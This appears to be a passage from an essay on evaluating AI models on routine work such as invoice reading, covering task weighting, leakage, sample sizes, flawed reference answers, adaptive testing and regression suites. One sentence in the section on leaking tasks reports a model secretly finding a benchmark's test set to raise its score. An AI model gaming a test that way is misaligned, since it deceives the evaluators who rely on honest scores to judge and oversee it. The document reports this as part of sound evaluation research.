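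The weights can also reflect hours or harm, as with the usage figures earlier, but the tester should choose them before seeing results and publish the scores for each group. Sun does this in SQBench, where tasks that combine several skills make up 27% of the suite but get 60% of the weight. This weighting raises Kimi K3's score from 54.5% to 60.5%. Kimi K3 came first under all five sets of weights Sun tried, but the order of the mid-ranked models changed.

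### Replacing tasks that leak

A published task can end up in a model's training data, and a model with internet access may look up the answer. *Relay-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos, a model not released to the general public, secretly found a benchmark's test set to raise its score.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep their tasks private, as does Sun, who acknowledges that outsiders therefore can't inspect the tasks or the marking. A neutral organisation can partly solve this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme announced in July 2026 in which researchers contribute data, NIST tests leading models on it, and the models' developers never see it. Testing a hosted model still requires sending the tasks to the developer's computers, so a private suite also needs an agreement that the developer won't train on its tasks.

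Routine work produces new tasks every day, so a department could replace the oldest twelfth of its test invoices each month with a random selection of new ones. It should drop invoices by age, never because models pass them, or the suite would gradually become a hard one. If a new model does much better on the old invoices than on the latest ones, the old ones may have leaked into its training data, or the latest may be harder. Testing an older model, trained before any of the invoices existed, can help show which, because its scores should differ only if the difficulty has changed.

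### How many tasks are enough?

If a model fails each task independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tasks, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Errors in 10,000 invoices at that limit |
|---|---|---|
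| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to eight sets of harmful prompts. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts, and seven of the sets have at least that many. None is large enough to rule out a 0.1% rate, which takes about 3,000 prompts, since the largest set has 2,100.

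Good models will often fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tasks without a mistake. Even a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would make at least one mistake about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow one failure if they use about 4,740 tasks, but they have to decide this in advance.

The tasks also have to be independent. Suppose a department tests a model on 3,000 invoices from only 30 suppliers, and the model either can or can't read a given supplier's layout. If the model makes no errors, the result is evidence about only 30 layouts, so the upper limit for the share of layouts it can't read is about 10%.

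Comparing two models takes more tasks than testing one. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for a 5% significance level, so the test would find a difference between two equally good models only 5% of the time. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 tasks per model. The models should fail about 47 and 23 of them, respectively. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000 tasks per model.

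Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the worse model fails every task the better one fails, plus some others, about 1,570 tasks are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. If their failures overlap no more than chance would predict, using the same tasks gives almost no reduction.

These calculations assume that the reference answers are right. If 0.5% of them are wrong, each model gets about 23 extra failures in 4,700 tasks, which is as large as the difference between the two models' failure counts. The measured failure rates become about 1.5% and 1%, and the tester needs about 7,800 tasks per model to tell them apart, instead of 4,700. A perfect model would seem to fail 15 of 3,000 tasks.

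The ranking stays correct if the wrong reference answers affect both models equally, but they may not. Suppose the worse model fails 1% of tasks and the better one fails 0.5%. To save time, the tester has the worse model draft the reference answers, and the checkers miss half of its mistakes. Those mistakes now count as correct, so the worse model seems to fail only 0.5% of tasks. The better model is marked wrong for answering those same tasks correctly, so it seems to fail 1%. This reverses the ranking, even though only one reference answer in 200 is wrong.

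Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that rate, takes 10 million runs. They looked for a way to need fewer runs by testing three small models on several school maths problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers.

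The failures clustered in a few versions. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. There are 24 blue golf balls, but the model gpt-oss-20b answered 12. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of the model's failures on this problem.

A tester who finds such a pattern can test the values that cause trouble more often and give each failure on them less weight. If credit notes are one document in 100 but make up half of the test, each failure on a credit note counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The method reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156, though in another case by a factor of only about four. It works only if the tester can generate many variants with known answers, and it wouldn't help much with failures that occur at random.

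### Four objections

A routine suite can still reveal large differences between models that score over 99%. Leading models might score that high on clear, familiar tasks from the first day, and most researchers would call the suite saturated. But Kim and colleagues tested models on versions of one maths problem, taking each model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each version, and found that gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of versions while a small Qwen model failed 0.061%. The Qwen model failed 2.4 times as often, though both scores would round to 100% on an ordinary leaderboard.

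So the ceiling makes the measurement expensive but still possible. If tasks cost about as much as in GardenBench, running 4,700 of them on all 16 models would cost roughly $2,300, less than a quarter of the $9,600 it costs to run one model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Checking the answers costs more, because at three minutes per invoice, 4,700 invoices take 235 hours. The suite still can't show which of two excellent models is better at difficult work.

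Developers could also train on routine tasks more easily than on research mathematics. That training would be welcome if it helped models read invoices they had never seen, which is what customers want. The suite's scores would be misleading only if models memorised the answers or learned the quirks of that suite. Fresh, private tasks from many sources make both less likely, although a developer could still concentrate on the kinds of work in the suite and neglect others.

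Scores on different benchmarks agree closely, so the results of a routine-task suite would often just repeat what general ability predicts. But SQBench includes a difference that general ability can't explain, because both results come from the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47.1% at its high reasoning setting and 36.8% at its maximum. On the tasks that combine several skills, it passed 36 of 60 at the high setting and only 26 at the maximum. Perhaps it ran into the benchmark's time and token limits more often at the maximum. Sun ran each task only once, so some of the gap may be luck.

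Claude Fable 5 was the most expensive model tested on GardenBench, but it scored 14 points below GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence about routine work, because there are so few tests and an answer counts only if it matches the expected text exactly. Still, it shows why general ability isn't a substitute for testing models on routine tasks. If a well-made routine suite ranked several generations of models in the same order as the hard suites, people could reasonably stop paying for it, but nobody has the data yet to know whether it would. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University asked the agency to treat reliability as a main objective of evaluation in its own right, because accuracy alone isn't enough.

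The best argument against a public suite is that users should test models on their own work. A company's own invoices represent its workload better than anyone else's, and no public suite can include its supplier list or house rules. NIST's approach partly supports this argument. In August 2026, it introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems in actual use, which organisations can adapt to each application because requirements vary so much (NIST, 2026).

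But a small firm is unlikely to check 4,700 invoices by hand, and someone who uses a chatbot at home won't test it at all. Many organisations need the same things done, such as reading invoices, sorting emails and booking meetings. A shared suite would let them share the work of checking, and it would give developers a public reason to reduce errors that hard suites don't show. A firm could then use a few hundred of its own documents to look for problems specific to it.

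A public suite therefore seems worth having for common tasks whose answers people can check. It is harder to justify for recipes or travel plans, where the right answer is a matter of taste and a mistake does little harm. For those tasks, user preferences are probably more informative than an error rate.

### Other ways to keep track of routine work

A random sample isn't the only alternative to a hard suite, and some of the others are cheaper.

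| Method | Best used for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of routine tasks | Estimating how often a model fails in a given workload | Needs thousands of checked tasks |
| Scores by difficulty band | Letting buyers apply their own mix of tasks | Easy bands are often too small |
| Adaptive testing | Ranking models by ability with few questions | Skips the tasks that reveal slips |
| Live monitoring | Finding problems in actual use | Users meet the errors first |
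| Regression tests | Making sure that old mistakes don't return | Can't estimate the rate of new ones |

Reporting scores by difficulty band would be the easiest change for existing suites. Buyers could then weight the bands to match their own workload instead of relying on the builder's mix. Vendrow and colleagues do something similar with six sets of maths questions, ranging from single sums to high-school problems. They look for the hardest set on which a model makes no mistakes and call that set the model's reliability frontier.

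The difficulty bands have to reflect how hard the tasks are for models. In GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for 22 models. The easy band also has to be large. SQBench has 56 easy tasks, and a model that passed all of them could still fail 5% of similar ones.

Adaptive testing instead asks each model only the most informative questions. Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. They first used the results of 102 models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Every model starts with the same question. After each answer, the test estimates the model's ability and picks the question that is most informative at that level, so a right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.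 The test stops after a set number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough.

Fluid Benchmarking needs far fewer questions than random selection. Hofmann and colleagues measured how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The average distance was 9.1 places with 500 random questions scored by ordinary accuracy, and 8.8 with only 50 questions chosen by Fluid Benchmarking. On MMLU, the method gave better results than random selection while using fifty times fewer questions. It also mostly avoids faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A test of 100 random MMLU questions included 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

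These results come from six models in the first stage of training, and the difficulty estimates need regular updates. If none of the 102 models solved a question, the method can't determine whether it is slightly or far too hard for them. A more basic problem for routine work is that questions a model nearly always passes provide little information about its ability, so the test soon stops using them. A strong model could get one invoice in 50 wrong without Fluid Benchmarking ever testing it on an invoice.

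Live monitoring uses the real workload, so nobody has to guess what users will send. But according to Anthropic's guide, problems reach users before anyone knows about them, the signals are noisy, and there are no reference answers. A department can supply the answers by having someone check 100 random invoices a week. That makes 5,200 in a year, more than the 4,700 needed to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. To compare two models this way, the department has to send the same invoices to both.

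Software teams also keep regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The guide recommends running them alongside capability tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, because they show what a model still has to learn. Regression tests should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any drop is a warning. Once a model reliably passes a capability test, the test can "graduate" to the regression suite.

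A team can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a training page for software teams, adds that every incident in a live product should become a test and stay in the suite. Unlike the Unreasonable Benchmark, which retires questions that models have solved, a regression suite keeps solved tasks because a later model or changed instructions could bring the mistake back.

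Such a small suite will miss many new faults. If an update breaks one task in 100 at random, a suite of 50 has only a 39% chance of including a broken task. A high score also doesn't show that the failure rate is low, because the team has kept tasks that the model passes. This is the reverse of the selection effect in hard suites. In the earlier pool of 1,000 tasks, the model has a 90% chance of success on half and a 10% chance on the other half. Keeping the tasks that it passes once leaves 450 easier ones and 50 harder ones. It should score 82% on these in a retest, although its average on the whole pool is 50%.

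A billing department could combine several of these methods. It could use hard-suite scores to pick a few models, compare them on a random sample of old invoices, and check some of the chosen model's work every week. Whenever it finds a misread invoice, it should add that invoice to the regression tests, but include it in later random samples only if it is drawn by chance.
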